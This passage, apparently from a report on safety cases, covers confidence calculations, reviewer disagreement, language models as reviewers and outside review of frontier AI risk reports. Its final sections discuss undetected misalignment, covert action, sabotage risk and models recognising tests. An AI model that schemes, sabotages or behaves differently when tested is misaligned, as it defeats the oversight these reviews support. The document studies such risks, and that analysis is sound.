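The system would also have to detect when it had left its operating conditions. An early version of the anomaly detector analysed the whole image and showed promise at recognising nightfall and heavy fog, but it was poor at rejecting basic shapes. The team therefore restricted it to the area around the detected object. This was sensible in the simulator, where it is never night, but a real car would need some other way to tell that it was dark.

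The most serious change concerns the response to unfamiliar input. SMIRK does not brake for it, and the safety case treats this as acceptable because the driver can take over. In simulation, this meant rejecting some images of a construction worker. On a real road, many people would look unfamiliar to a network trained on three simulated figures, and each rejection would leave the driver less than four seconds to react. The missed-pedestrian hazard is rated as highly controllable because the driver can brake. A safety case for a real car would need evidence that drivers do brake in that time, including drivers who have come to rely on the system.

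## If a case passes all three tests, how much confidence does it deserve?

A case can be well-formed, valid and complete and still deserve little confidence. A valid step guarantees its parent claim only if every subclaim is true, so any doubt about the subclaims carries over to the parent. Suppose a claim about the pedestrian detector rests on ten subclaims, and the team is 95% confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With a hundred subclaims, it would be about 0.6%. To be 95% confident that all ten are true, the team would have to be about 99.5% confident in each.

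The 60% is a minimum for the parent claim, because the detector might find pedestrians reliably even if one of the subclaims, such as that the testers were independent, were false. But the team would then be right by luck and not because of its argument.

The figure changes if the subclaims aren't independent. If all ten depend on the same set of labelled images, they may be true or false together, and the team can be 95% confident in all of them at once. If the doubts don't overlap at all, each 5% covers a different way for the argument to fail, so they add up to 50% and leave 50% confidence. An assessor who doesn't know how the doubts overlap can conclude only that the confidence is between 50% and 95%.

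*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that multiplying confidences also penalizes more thorough cases. Every extra claim lowers the result unless the team is certain of it, so an author who writes down the side claims that a step needs gets a lower figure than one who leaves them out.

### How subclaims combine

For several years Bloomfield and Rushby offered two general calculations: multiply the confidences, or add up the doubts, where doubt is one minus confidence. In December 2025 they stopped recommending either for general use. Both give very low figures at the top of a large case, and both largely ignore the shape of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby now want the assessor to choose a calculation according to how the subclaims are related. They illustrate the options with three subclaims in which the assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

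| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so assume the worst | Add the doubts | 55% |
| Independent, and all needed | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, with 89% and 95% for the later subclaims given the earlier ones | 76.1% |
| Each deals with its own equal share of the concerns | Average the confidences | 85% |
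| One deals with everything that the others do | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the same claim in a different way, with independent doubts | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The result ranges from 55% to 99.7%, so the assessor's view of how the subclaims are related can matter more than the confidence in any one of them.

The last row applies to a claim such as "the software contains no unreachable code", supported both by testing and by static analysis, which examines the code without running it. With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, giving 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by the assessor's 90% confidence that the two methods are independent, and get 89.5%. That is lower than the confidence from testing alone, but extra evidence for a claim shouldn't reduce confidence in it. By their own rule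 for overlapping subclaims, the answer can't fall below 95%.

The average is also easy to misuse. In one example, confidence is 90% for a hazard that accounts for 60% of the concerns, 95% for another that accounts for 30%, and 80% for the remaining 10%. The weighted average is 90.5%. This makes sense if the 80% means the team has removed 80% of the concerns in the last group. But if it means there is an 80% chance the team has dealt with that group, the chance that it has dealt with all three can't be more than 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence as the probability that a claim is true, which encourages the second reading.

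### Does the evidence separate the claim from its negation?

All these calculations start from confidence in the lowest claims, which rest directly on evidence. The natural measure of that confidence is P(c | e), the probability that claim c is true given evidence e. But this can be high just because the assessor already believed the claim. In their 2020 manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want assessors to ask how well the evidence discriminates between the claim and its negation, ¬c, by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

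One measure goes back to the wartime codebreaking work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good:

log [ P(e | c) / P(e | ¬c) ]

Another, by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, always lies between −1 and 1:

[ P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c) ] / [ P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c) ]

Both are zero if the evidence is equally likely either way, positive if it favours the claim, and negative if it counts against it.

Suppose the claim is that the pedestrian detector misses at most 5% of pedestrians in every condition, and that the assessor is 90% confident of this before any test. The detector then passes a test. The table compares a test on dry days only with one that includes wet nights, using invented probabilities:

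| | Dry days only | Includes wet nights |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if the claim is true | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of passing if the claim is false | 90% | 10% |
| Good's measure (base 10) | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Confidence after the pass | 90.5% | 98.8% |

A detector that breaks the limit probably does so at night, so it would usually pass the daytime test too. An assessor who accepted any claim above 90% would accept this one after the daytime test, even though the test added almost no evidence.

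The manifesto's example concerns a test oracle, which decides whether the outcome of a test is correct. For the pedestrian detector, the oracle is the set of boxes that people have drawn around pedestrians. The claim is that the oracle is sound, and the evidence is that engineers validated it extensively against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed even a little since then, the validation shows nothing about how the oracle handles the changed requirements. In that case, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude, the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure is zero and the evidence is worthless.

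A measure of zero is right if all the remaining doubt is about the changed requirements. If the oracle could also be wrong about the unchanged ones, the old validation still rules out some ways it could be unsound, so the measure should be slightly above zero. The question is useful either way, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer assessors to answer it with "low", "medium" or "high" instead of numbers. They don't set a threshold for how much weight is enough.

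Their 2025 report returns to test oracles with a Bayesian network, a diagram of events joined by arrows, with a table for each event giving its probability under each combination of the events that influence it. They admit that their probabilities were "plucked from the air". Correct software passes its tests 98.5% of the time and incorrect software passes 33.1% of the time, partly because the oracle is poor. If the software passes, the probability that it is correct is 99.5%, but their starting figures already imply a probability of 98.5% before any testing. The Kemeny–Oppenheim measure is only about 0.5. They then require a specification whose errors tests are likely to expose, which improves the oracle. Incorrect software now passes 13.3% of the time, and the measure rises to about 0.76.

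The same reasoning applies to a second piece of evidence. Barrett's frontier AI study, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, gives a formula from Assurance 2.0 for how much evidence e₂ adds to evidence e₁:

P(c | e₁, e₂) / P(c | e₁) = P(e₂ | c, e₁) / P(e₂ | e₁)

The right-hand side is large if e₂ would be surprising given e₁ alone but expected if the claim were also true. After the detector passes a test in one city, it would be expected to pass on more images of the same streets, so a second pass there adds less than a pass in a different city with different weather and clothing.

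### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability can hide the difference between balanced evidence and no evidence, because an assessor might put either at 50%. Subjective logic, a system of reasoning set out by Audun Jøsang, avoids this by splitting an opinion about a claim into three numbers that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues apply it to the traffic-cone detector described earlier, which found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106. For r successes and s failures, the formulas are

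belief = r / (r + s + W)
disbelief = s / (r + s + W)
uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

W is a constant, usually 2, that controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. With 2,334 successes and 106 failures, the denominator is 2,442, so belief is 0.9558, disbelief 0.0434 and uncertainty 0.0008. An opinion also has a base rate, usually 0.5, which is the fraction of the uncertainty added to belief to get a single probability. Here the probability is 0.9558 plus half of 0.0008, or about 0.956.

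The uncertainty is tiny only because the sample is large. It would be just as small if all 2,440 cones had stood on one stretch of motorway in good light. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues therefore add uncertainty to the opinion, for example because the team may not know enough about the data set's quality. How much to add is a matter of judgement. Suppose an assessor moves a fifth of the belief and a fifth of the disbelief to uncertainty. The opinion becomes roughly 0.765 belief, 0.035 disbelief and 0.2 uncertainty, and the single probability falls to about 0.865. By the formulas above, eight observations would give an uncertainty of 0.2, so this assessor in effect gives the whole test the weight of eight cones.

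The original figure has another problem. A belief of 0.9558 is essentially the share of cones that the detector found, not confidence that the detector is good enough. If the requirement were to find 90% of cones, the test would make it almost certain that the detector meets it on similar data. If the requirement were 97%, the test would make it almost certain that the detector fails, yet the three numbers would be the same. A safety case usually needs a claim about a requirement, so the assessor would have to calculate the probability that the true detection rate exceeds the required rate.

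### Changing confidence while the system runs

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues update the opinion with evidence from operation. They use safety performance indicators, an idea from UL 4600. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case, and crossing the threshold counts as evidence against the claim. Some indicators are lagging, such as the number of accidents. Others are leading, such as the number of low-confidence detections, and can warn of trouble before anyone is hurt.

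In the cone study, a frame of the simulated drive counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones in it. The software groups frames into windows of ten and computes an opinion from each window with the same formulas. A window with no violations gives a belief of 10/12, or 0.83, and an uncertainty of 0.17.

The software then combines this with the existing opinion by cumulative fusion, which amounts to adding the observations together. After one clean window, the opinion of 0.765, 0.035 and 0.2 becomes about 0.88, 0.02 and 0.10. Without the added uncertainty, the opinion would barely change, because ten frames are few compared with 2,440 cones.

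If a window contains a violation, the software also moves some belief directly to disbelief, in proportion to the belief that a violation occurred. If one of the ten frames is bad and the share moved is one twelfth, the opinion becomes about 0.76, 0.14 and 0.10. An ordinary statistical update would only count one more failure, giving 0.83, 0.07 and 0.10. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues chose the harsher rule because a violation may mean that the claim no longer holds, while a period without violations is only weak evidence that it does. Because of this rule, the result is no longer a standard estimate of how often the detector fails.

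In their simulations, the rule behaved as they intended. Belief fell when the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them, and then recovered slowly. In a drive without violations, belief rose and uncertainty shrank. In a short drive at night, some uncertainty remained because there was little evidence.

However, the indicator is a weak test of the claim. A detector that missed four in ten cones in every frame would never cross the threshold, and confidence in it would keep rising, even though the claim rests on a detection rate of 95.66%. A frame with no cones also counts as a success, so driving along a road without cones raises confidence in the cone detector. Stricter thresholds and ignoring empty frames would fix both faults. A harder problem is that the simulator records where every cone is, while on a real road nobody knows which cones the detector missed unless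 another sensor or a person checks. The method also assumes that windows are independent, although successive windows may show the same cones from slightly closer.

Confidence can also fall before an object detector makes any mistake. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a Bayesian network for the object detector in a self-parking car. A fault tree first identifies conditions that could contribute to a collision, such as fog, poor lighting and speed. The network links these conditions to the coverage of the training data, the model's own uncertainty and the adequacy of the tests. If the car's sensors detect rain, software enters this into the network and recalculates the confidence.

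This approach can account only for conditions that engineers include in the network, and experts supply many of the initial probabilities. One input, data coverage, is the share of samples that show relevant scenarios, so a thousand nearly identical photographs of one foggy car park would score well.

### From one claim to a whole argument

The cone study updates a single claim. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends subjective logic to a complete GSN argument. Every goal, assumption and item of evidence gets an opinion. Every link gets two opinions, one on how strongly the parent follows if its support is true and one on what to believe about the parent if the support is false. The link opinions make doubt about the reasoning explicit, whereas Assurance 2.0 puts much of that doubt into side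 claims.

If a goal has several supports, the assessor decides how they work together. The method multiplies the opinions on subclaims that must all be true, and uses the equivalent of "or" when any one would be enough, as with alternative safety measures. It fuses opinions from several sources of evidence about the same claim, using different versions of fusion for independent and dependent sources. The assessor can leave an assumption attached to a goal as a condition, or apply her opinion of it once and carry the reduced confidence upwards.

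Herd and colleagues work through a small argument with three items of evidence. They give every link a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and treat the support as necessary, so a parent claim is false if its support is false.

| Opinion on the evidence | Belief in the top claim | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known about any item | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Complete belief in all three | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |
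| Beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, with some disbelief in the last two | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Even perfect evidence leaves an uncertainty of 0.14, which comes entirely from the links. In the last row, belief in the top claim is higher than belief in the weakest evidence, because that evidence supports one of two alternative safety measures.

The example also shows why an assessor should test structure and completeness before calculating anything. One of its goals has no evidence. That goal is meant to reinforce another by fusion, but fusing complete ignorance with a real opinion leaves the real opinion unchanged. The missing evidence therefore doesn't lower the final figures, and someone who saw only those figures wouldn't know that a branch was empty.

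Herd and colleagues acknowledge that multiplication, the equivalent of "or" and cumulative fusion all assume independent evidence, which is often untrue when several measurements come from the same data set or model. In a case for one neural network, they normally will. A larger argument also needs more opinions on its links, and people have to supply most of them.

### Should anyone trust the numbers?

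The most damaging criticism of numerical confidence comes from Graydon and Michael Holloway, who examined 12 methods, including several based on Bayesian networks and several on theories of evidence related to subjective logic. By altering the examples originally used to present the methods, they showed that every method could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their 2025 method escapes these counterexamples, partly because they check soundness separately and don't rely on a probability to reveal a faulty argument. But no one has yet shown that cases with higher scores lead to fewer accidents, which would be the most convincing evidence.

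Many practitioners are sceptical of quantitative methods too. Simon Diemert and two colleagues at the University of Victoria interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases, for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* Thirteen had a negative opinion of these methods, and only two had used one on a real system. All 19 relied on some form of review, 12 had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists. One interviewee said that looking for defeaters had exposed about 25 problems that an organisation had missed in its earlier safety cases, roughly half of them hard to fix, whereas no one reported a comparable success from a quantitative method.

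The interviewees were sceptical because they doubted that experts could turn their knowledge into reliable numbers, and didn't know how to interpret the output, such as whether a result of 0.82 is enough to release the system. Some thought that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers tend to trust figures. The effort required is another obstacle. One method requires four numbers for each item at the bottom of the argument and three more for each parent, so a case with 500 elements would need well over a thousand.

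The sample was small and came from the researchers' own contacts, and most of the critics had never applied these methods to a real system. Their objections are evidence about why engineers don't use the methods, but not about whether the methods work. Only six of the 19 said they had used any confidence assessment, numerical or not, to support a decision to deploy.

Words can mislead as well. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, when officials understood "fair chance" differently. They contrast this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical estimates of risk despite engineers' serious concerns about how the O-rings would behave in the cold. Expressing a judgement as a number makes it easier to compare and dispute, but doesn't make it better informed.

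### Frontier AI

Steve Barrett and five colleagues at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce tried the older Assurance 2.0 calculations on a safety case for a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). The case is meant to show that the model poses no unacceptable risk of helping cyberattackers. In the part they examined, the main claim is that the developer would take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. Its three subclaims are that monitoring detects the attack within one day, that the developer revises the safety case within five days, and that the developer shuts down the model within one more day.

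Multiplying illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in what the evidence shows, and allowing for further doubt about the side claims, gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. Adding the doubts instead gave a negative confidence, which was rounded up to zero. To reach 95% confidence, each of the fragment's seven components would need about 99.3%, and the fragment is only a small part of the full case.

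Bloomfield and Rushby later argued that multiplication is exactly right for this fragment, because each stage depends on the one before. The product is the probability that all three stages meet their deadlines, but the parent claim requires only that the total delay stay within seven days. If detection took two days and revision took three, the developer could still shut down the model in time. So 20% is a minimum, and a direct estimate of the total delay might justify more confidence without any new evidence.

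Barrett's team also looked for a repeatable way to produce the starting probabilities. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of each other's answers and revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model now far behind the best, and gave the copies 40 professional roles, such as economist or policy analyst. They checked the procedure on 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known.

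Repeatable estimates are useful to an outside reviewer, but they can be consistently wrong. Fifty copies of one model have the same training and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts. The procedure also gives more weight to copies whose answers change least between rounds, which rewards consistency rather than accuracy.

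No such procedure can deal with all of the uncertainty. The fragment is about attacks of a kind that nobody has seen, so there is no record from which to estimate how quickly monitoring would detect one. Barrett's team suggest placing more emphasis on resilience, so that the system's safety depends less on foreseeing each threat.

They still found the numbers useful for deciding what to work on. An assessor can calculate how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted a particular defeater, then weigh that against the effort needed and the chance that the defeater is correct. Rough comparisons are enough for this, and an error that affects all the estimates equally may not change the order of priorities. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend similar "what if" exercises to find the weakest parts of an argument.

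A developer can also weaken the claim instead of trying to raise confidence in it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a team that is 90% confident that a system meets the third of four safety integrity levels. With some further modelling and assumptions, the team might be 99% confident that the system does better than the second level, which could be enough to justify using it where the risks are lower. For the pedestrian detector, the developer could claim a higher limit on missed pedestrians and reduce the maximum speed to compensate.

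## How reliably do people and software apply the criteria?

A program can do some structural checks, but the other tests depend on a reader noticing what is wrong. If two competent reviewers find different faults in the same argument, a case that satisfied one of them may have passed only because of who reviewed it.

### Two reviewers, nine pages

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) counts 45 fallacies in three safety arguments and records which reviewer found each one. The researchers chose arguments that a reader could follow without expert knowledge of the field. Two of the researchers, who both knew at least the basics of fallacies from philosophy, read each argument separately and marked the reasoning they thought was faulty. They then compared notes and agreed on a final list.

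One of the arguments came from Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic in Europe. It supported a plan to reduce the minimum vertical distance between aircraft so that more could use the same airspace. The reviewers read the nine pages written in GSN.

| Kind of fallacy | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 5 | 15 | 4 | 16 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
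| Red herring | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Misleading language | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Omission of key evidence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |

The first three kinds are faults of relevance, and they account for 20 of the 29. For example, a structural check would miss the fault in an argument whose goal was the claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one of the four premises beneath it was about validity. The others were that parts of the training had been specified, which doesn't show that the training is any good.

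The reviewers had only four findings in common. Part of the difference comes from how they counted. Fifteen of the 16 "wrong reasons" were the same inference repeated, and reviewer A marked only the first few while reviewer B marked them all. But agreement gets worse if the repeated inference counts once. Of the 15 distinct problems that remain, A found 12 and B found four, and the repeated inference is the only one they both found. Each reviewer also complained twice about ambiguous language, but about different passages.

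The reviewers also disagreed about the other two arguments. Reviewer B found no faults in a case for storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, while A found three, one of which the pair later agreed to drop. In a preliminary case for managing Europe's whole airspace, one found ten faults and the other eight, with four in common. Across all three arguments, the reviewers had eight of the 45 faults in common.

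The SMIRK team's capture–recapture calculation gives about 67 fallacies in the nine pages (15 × 18 ÷ 4), of which the reviewers would have missed 38. This estimate is very rough because the two reviewers had only four findings in common. It is probably too high if they tended to look for different things, as the table suggests.

The reviewers agreed on a final list after talking, so they seem to have differed mainly in which faults they noticed, and much less in what they accepted as a fault. Having several reviewers work separately before they meet should therefore help. If only one reviewer checks an argument and finds no faults, that is weak evidence that it has none.

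Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to find more fallacies, not to measure consistency, so their study can't show how often reviewers disagree in general. They do call the disparity between the two reviewers significant. Reviewer A had more experience with logic, which may be why A found more kinds of fault.

The reviewers did agree completely about one kind of fault. Both noticed that the whole-airspace case based the safety of the whole on the safety of each geographic area, and left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next area. Two instances are too few to show that reviewers spot such gaps reliably.

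Greenwell and colleagues then compiled a list of 33 fallacies in eight groups for safety engineers without training in logic. One fallacy, "arguing from ignorance", is about completeness. An author commits it by claiming that the team has identified all credible hazards because there is no evidence of others. The claim is not a fallacy if the author can cite a thorough search that found no others. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials with students and engineers to find out whether the list makes reviewers more accurate.

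### Nimrod and confirmation bias

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but it had missed the key dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the people responsible had prepared the case with proper skill, care and attention. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, quotes his verdict that the case was "riddled with errors" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

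Haddon-Cave also called the Nimrod case a paperwork exercise, and reminded engineers that safety cases "are about managing risk, not assuming safety". A finished document with a reassuring conclusion can do harm if people stop looking for dangers because they believe somebody has already looked. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has made a similar criticism of safety cases in general. According to Habli and colleagues, she suggests that safety cases may have negative effects even apart from their cost.

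Hawkins summarises Leveson's criticisms as three problems. The first is confirmation bias, since an author whose task is to show that a system is safe will tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. The second is that teams often write the case after development, when it can no longer influence the design and there is pressure to approve what already exists. The third is that people end up writing the case only because someone requires it.

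With the pedestrian detector, the bias could arise without any dishonesty. If the test score is 80%, the team will look for a reason and may find wrong labels or a fault in the test program. If the score is 99.5%, nobody has an obvious reason to look, so nobody finds that the test images came from the same drives as the training images. Because the team checks low scores more carefully than high ones, the errors that remain are mostly those that make the detector look better.

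None of the three tests directly detects an author's bias. A biased author can draw a well-formed diagram, and can make each step valid by adding side claims that she sincerely believes. The completeness test is the most vulnerable, because the reviewer would have to think of the hazard that the author didn't want to find.

### How advocates reply

Habli and colleagues, who advocate safety cases, regard confirmation bias as a credible worry. They reject some other objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. Researchers at York and Adelard were already recommending in the 1990s and around 2000 that the case develop alongside the system, but Leveson's complaint is about what engineers do in practice.

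They also object to the question "do safety cases work?". Hardly anyone has shown that any safety activity works, because accidents are rare and no company will develop the same system twice to compare methods. They would rather ask whether and when a regime of safety cases is better than alternatives such as detailed standards for each industry. To answer that, they want researchers to write down rival accounts of how safety cases affect engineers' behaviour, including accounts in which the effect is bad, and compare them with what happens in real projects. They warn that without such evidence the field risks a "crisis of legitimacy".

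Hawkins, who co-wrote that reply, thinks engineers can counter the bias with a better process for using existing notations, which he considers good enough. His method treats the top claim of an insulin pump's case, "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use", as a proposal to investigate. The engineer writing the case breaks this claim down into claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Before breaking those down further, she has to look for reasons why the argument might be wrong and deal with them. Independent reviewers examine the case when it is ready, possibly several times during development, and the team updates it when the system or its use changes.

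He also wants authors to separate the argument that the team has reduced the risk from the argument that the evidence is trustworthy. Mixing the two produces long, rambling cases in which a reader can lose sight of the hazards.

Searching for objections at every level should weaken the bias, and it takes less effort than discovering a flaw at the end. But the person who proposes a claim also raises most of the challenges to it, and may choose ones that are easy to answer. The pump is a simplified example that illustrates the method. Researchers could test whether the method reduces bias by planting faults in a design and counting how many each method exposes.

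### Language models as reviewers

Software could help with reviewing because fatigue doesn't affect it, even in a 500-page case, and a team can run it many times. In 2025 Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could apply the four steps of SCSC's review, from comprehension to criticism.

They collected five published GSN cases and used one only as a worked example. The five were for a lane management system, the trajectory predictor of Baidu Apollo, a patient-controlled painkiller pump, an instant-messaging server and a highly automated driving system. The pump and messaging cases contained known faults. Some elements in both had duplicate identifiers, and several messaging goals had no support because the original authors had run out of space.

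Yu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash review four cases, using three kinds of prompt. The first described GSN and the review step. The second added step-by-step instructions to list each issue, explain it and suggest a fix. The third also included the worked example with a review written by a person. There were four review steps, and they ran every combination of model, prompt, case and step five times, which produced 960 reviews.

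Each model scored the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). The models' average scores all lay between 2.5 and 3.75, with DeepSeek-R1 the harshest, but the models disagreed about particular cases. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was below zero in nine of 12 comparisons. Kappa is a strict measure here, because it treats scores of 2 and 3 as disagreeing as much as scores of 1 and 5. Even so, the models' scores are little use for deciding which of two cases is better.

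The researchers also judged the reviews themselves, on how informative, coherent and useful they were. The scale again ran from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). These are the averages over all three qualities:

| Model | Basic prompt | With step-by-step instructions | With instructions and worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
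| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

DeepSeek-R1 did best, with GPT-4.1 close behind. The step-by-step instructions mattered far more than the worked example. With a basic prompt, the models tended to give vague advice that would fit almost any case.

The models were most useful on the well-formedness step. DeepSeek-R1's best-prompted reviews scored 1.9 for usefulness on that step and between 2.8 and 3.0 on the other three, where a lower score is better. But the models often found only some of the duplicate identifiers and sometimes overlooked undeveloped goals. A short program would find all of them.

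The models' errors could be misleading. The pump's case had two goals labelled G3, one about overinfusion and the other about underinfusion. Gemini's review listed both as unsupported, although the second had several elements beneath it. Other reviews referred to elements that didn't exist. On the expressive sufficiency step, the models' reviews often included objections about external documents that the case cited but the models hadn't been given. A person with the documents would have to review and dismiss these objections.

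Some reviews were good. DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified that the claim "'Overinfusion' is mitigated" had no evidence, and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. It also reasonably flagged the Baidu Apollo case for using the same operational test logs to support a design goal and an operational goal, since the logs might not cover both.

We can't tell from the ratings how many real faults the models missed, because Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of faults to compare the reviews with. Instead, two of them agreed on rating guidelines using a sample, and one then rated all 960 reviews. The Eurocontrol result is a reason for some caution about a single person's ratings. A stronger test would plant known errors, such as Apollo's impossible limit of 0.001 metres, in a sound case and count how many each human or machine reviewer found.

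The four models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025 and are far behind the best models of late 2026. Their scores show what kinds of mistake to look for, but not how often a current model would make them.

Graydon, who had earlier called for experiments on formal arguments, reviewed the research on language models in assurance with Lehman in 2025. According to Yu and colleagues, they found that more research was needed to tell whether the models could do these tasks. Diemert and colleagues warned the same year of automation bias, where people may rely on a model's review and read the case less carefully themselves. Checking the model's output could also take as much time as the model saves.

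Habli and colleagues raise the possibility that safety cases work mainly by making engineers think about their system. If so, there is a further risk: letting one model write the case and another review it could leave a team with a better document but a worse understanding of its own product. The risk is smaller if a model only adds objections to a review that people have already done.

### Outside review of a frontier developer

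Outside review of the most capable general-purpose models has begun to take a recognisable form. *Risk Report* (August 2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes an argument about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The argument's eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that harm from known misalignment is likely to be low, that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in some of the remaining cases.

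The seventh claim is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the team has thought of the ways harm could come about. This is the side claim about completeness, and Anthropic states it openly, so a reviewer can challenge it.

The claim about undetected misalignment is an inductive step from four subclaims, which concern experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misbehaviour, how Anthropic trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Anthropic says two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that it is "very unlikely". That follows only if the four lines of evidence are largely independent. If the good record of earlier models comes from similar alignment tests, a flaw in the tests weakens two of the four. Anthropic lists one such flaw as a limitation,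 which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

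METR therefore accepted the conclusion but not the argument for it. In the terms of Assurance 2.0, the top claim may be true while the argument is unsound. This matters for the next model, because limited capability is no longer a reason for confidence once models become more capable. A verdict of "low risk" alone would have given the company less reason to strengthen the other parts of the argument.

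Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could criticise the argument but not audit the evidence behind it. SCSC treats that audit as a separate step. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR changed some wording and explanations but none of its conclusions.

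METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments since 2025, with varying access and verdicts. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts, and both the report and the review changed during the process. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and also drew on its own tests of the model, so some of its evidence did not come through Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report. The objection led to changes in the case, which is the main benefit that advocates claim for review.

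An evaluator's access depends on company policy, and METR had much more of it by November, when it examined the corresponding section of the August report. Its staff saw a private version of the report and extensive other data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for the wider assessment, and that the company then redacted the most important evidence from the published results. Critics also question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

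Because of redactions, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, just as METR once had to trust Anthropic's. METR reduces the problem by disclosing redactions that were important to its conclusions. A review by a second group with the same access would help more, since it would show how much a verdict depends on the reviewer.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for auditors. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, writes that companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. Anthropic's eight claims are a step towards the structure she wants,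 but most of them still use terms such as "unlikely" and "low", and it is hard to say what observation would prove them false.

Anthropic's report also contains two pages of review by Claude. This use of a language model as a reviewer is newer than the 2025 experiment and more awkward, because Claude was reviewing an argument about the safety of Claude models. If the models had an undetected misalignment, their review would be unreliable when it mattered most. Claude could still find arithmetic errors or gaps in the reasoning, which a person can confirm without trusting Claude.

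### Do frontier AI developers build safety cases properly?

Some assurance specialists think the problems start before anyone reviews a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine the research on safety cases for frontier AI, much of which builds on papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues. Those papers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if researchers adopt the term "safety case" without the methods those industries use.

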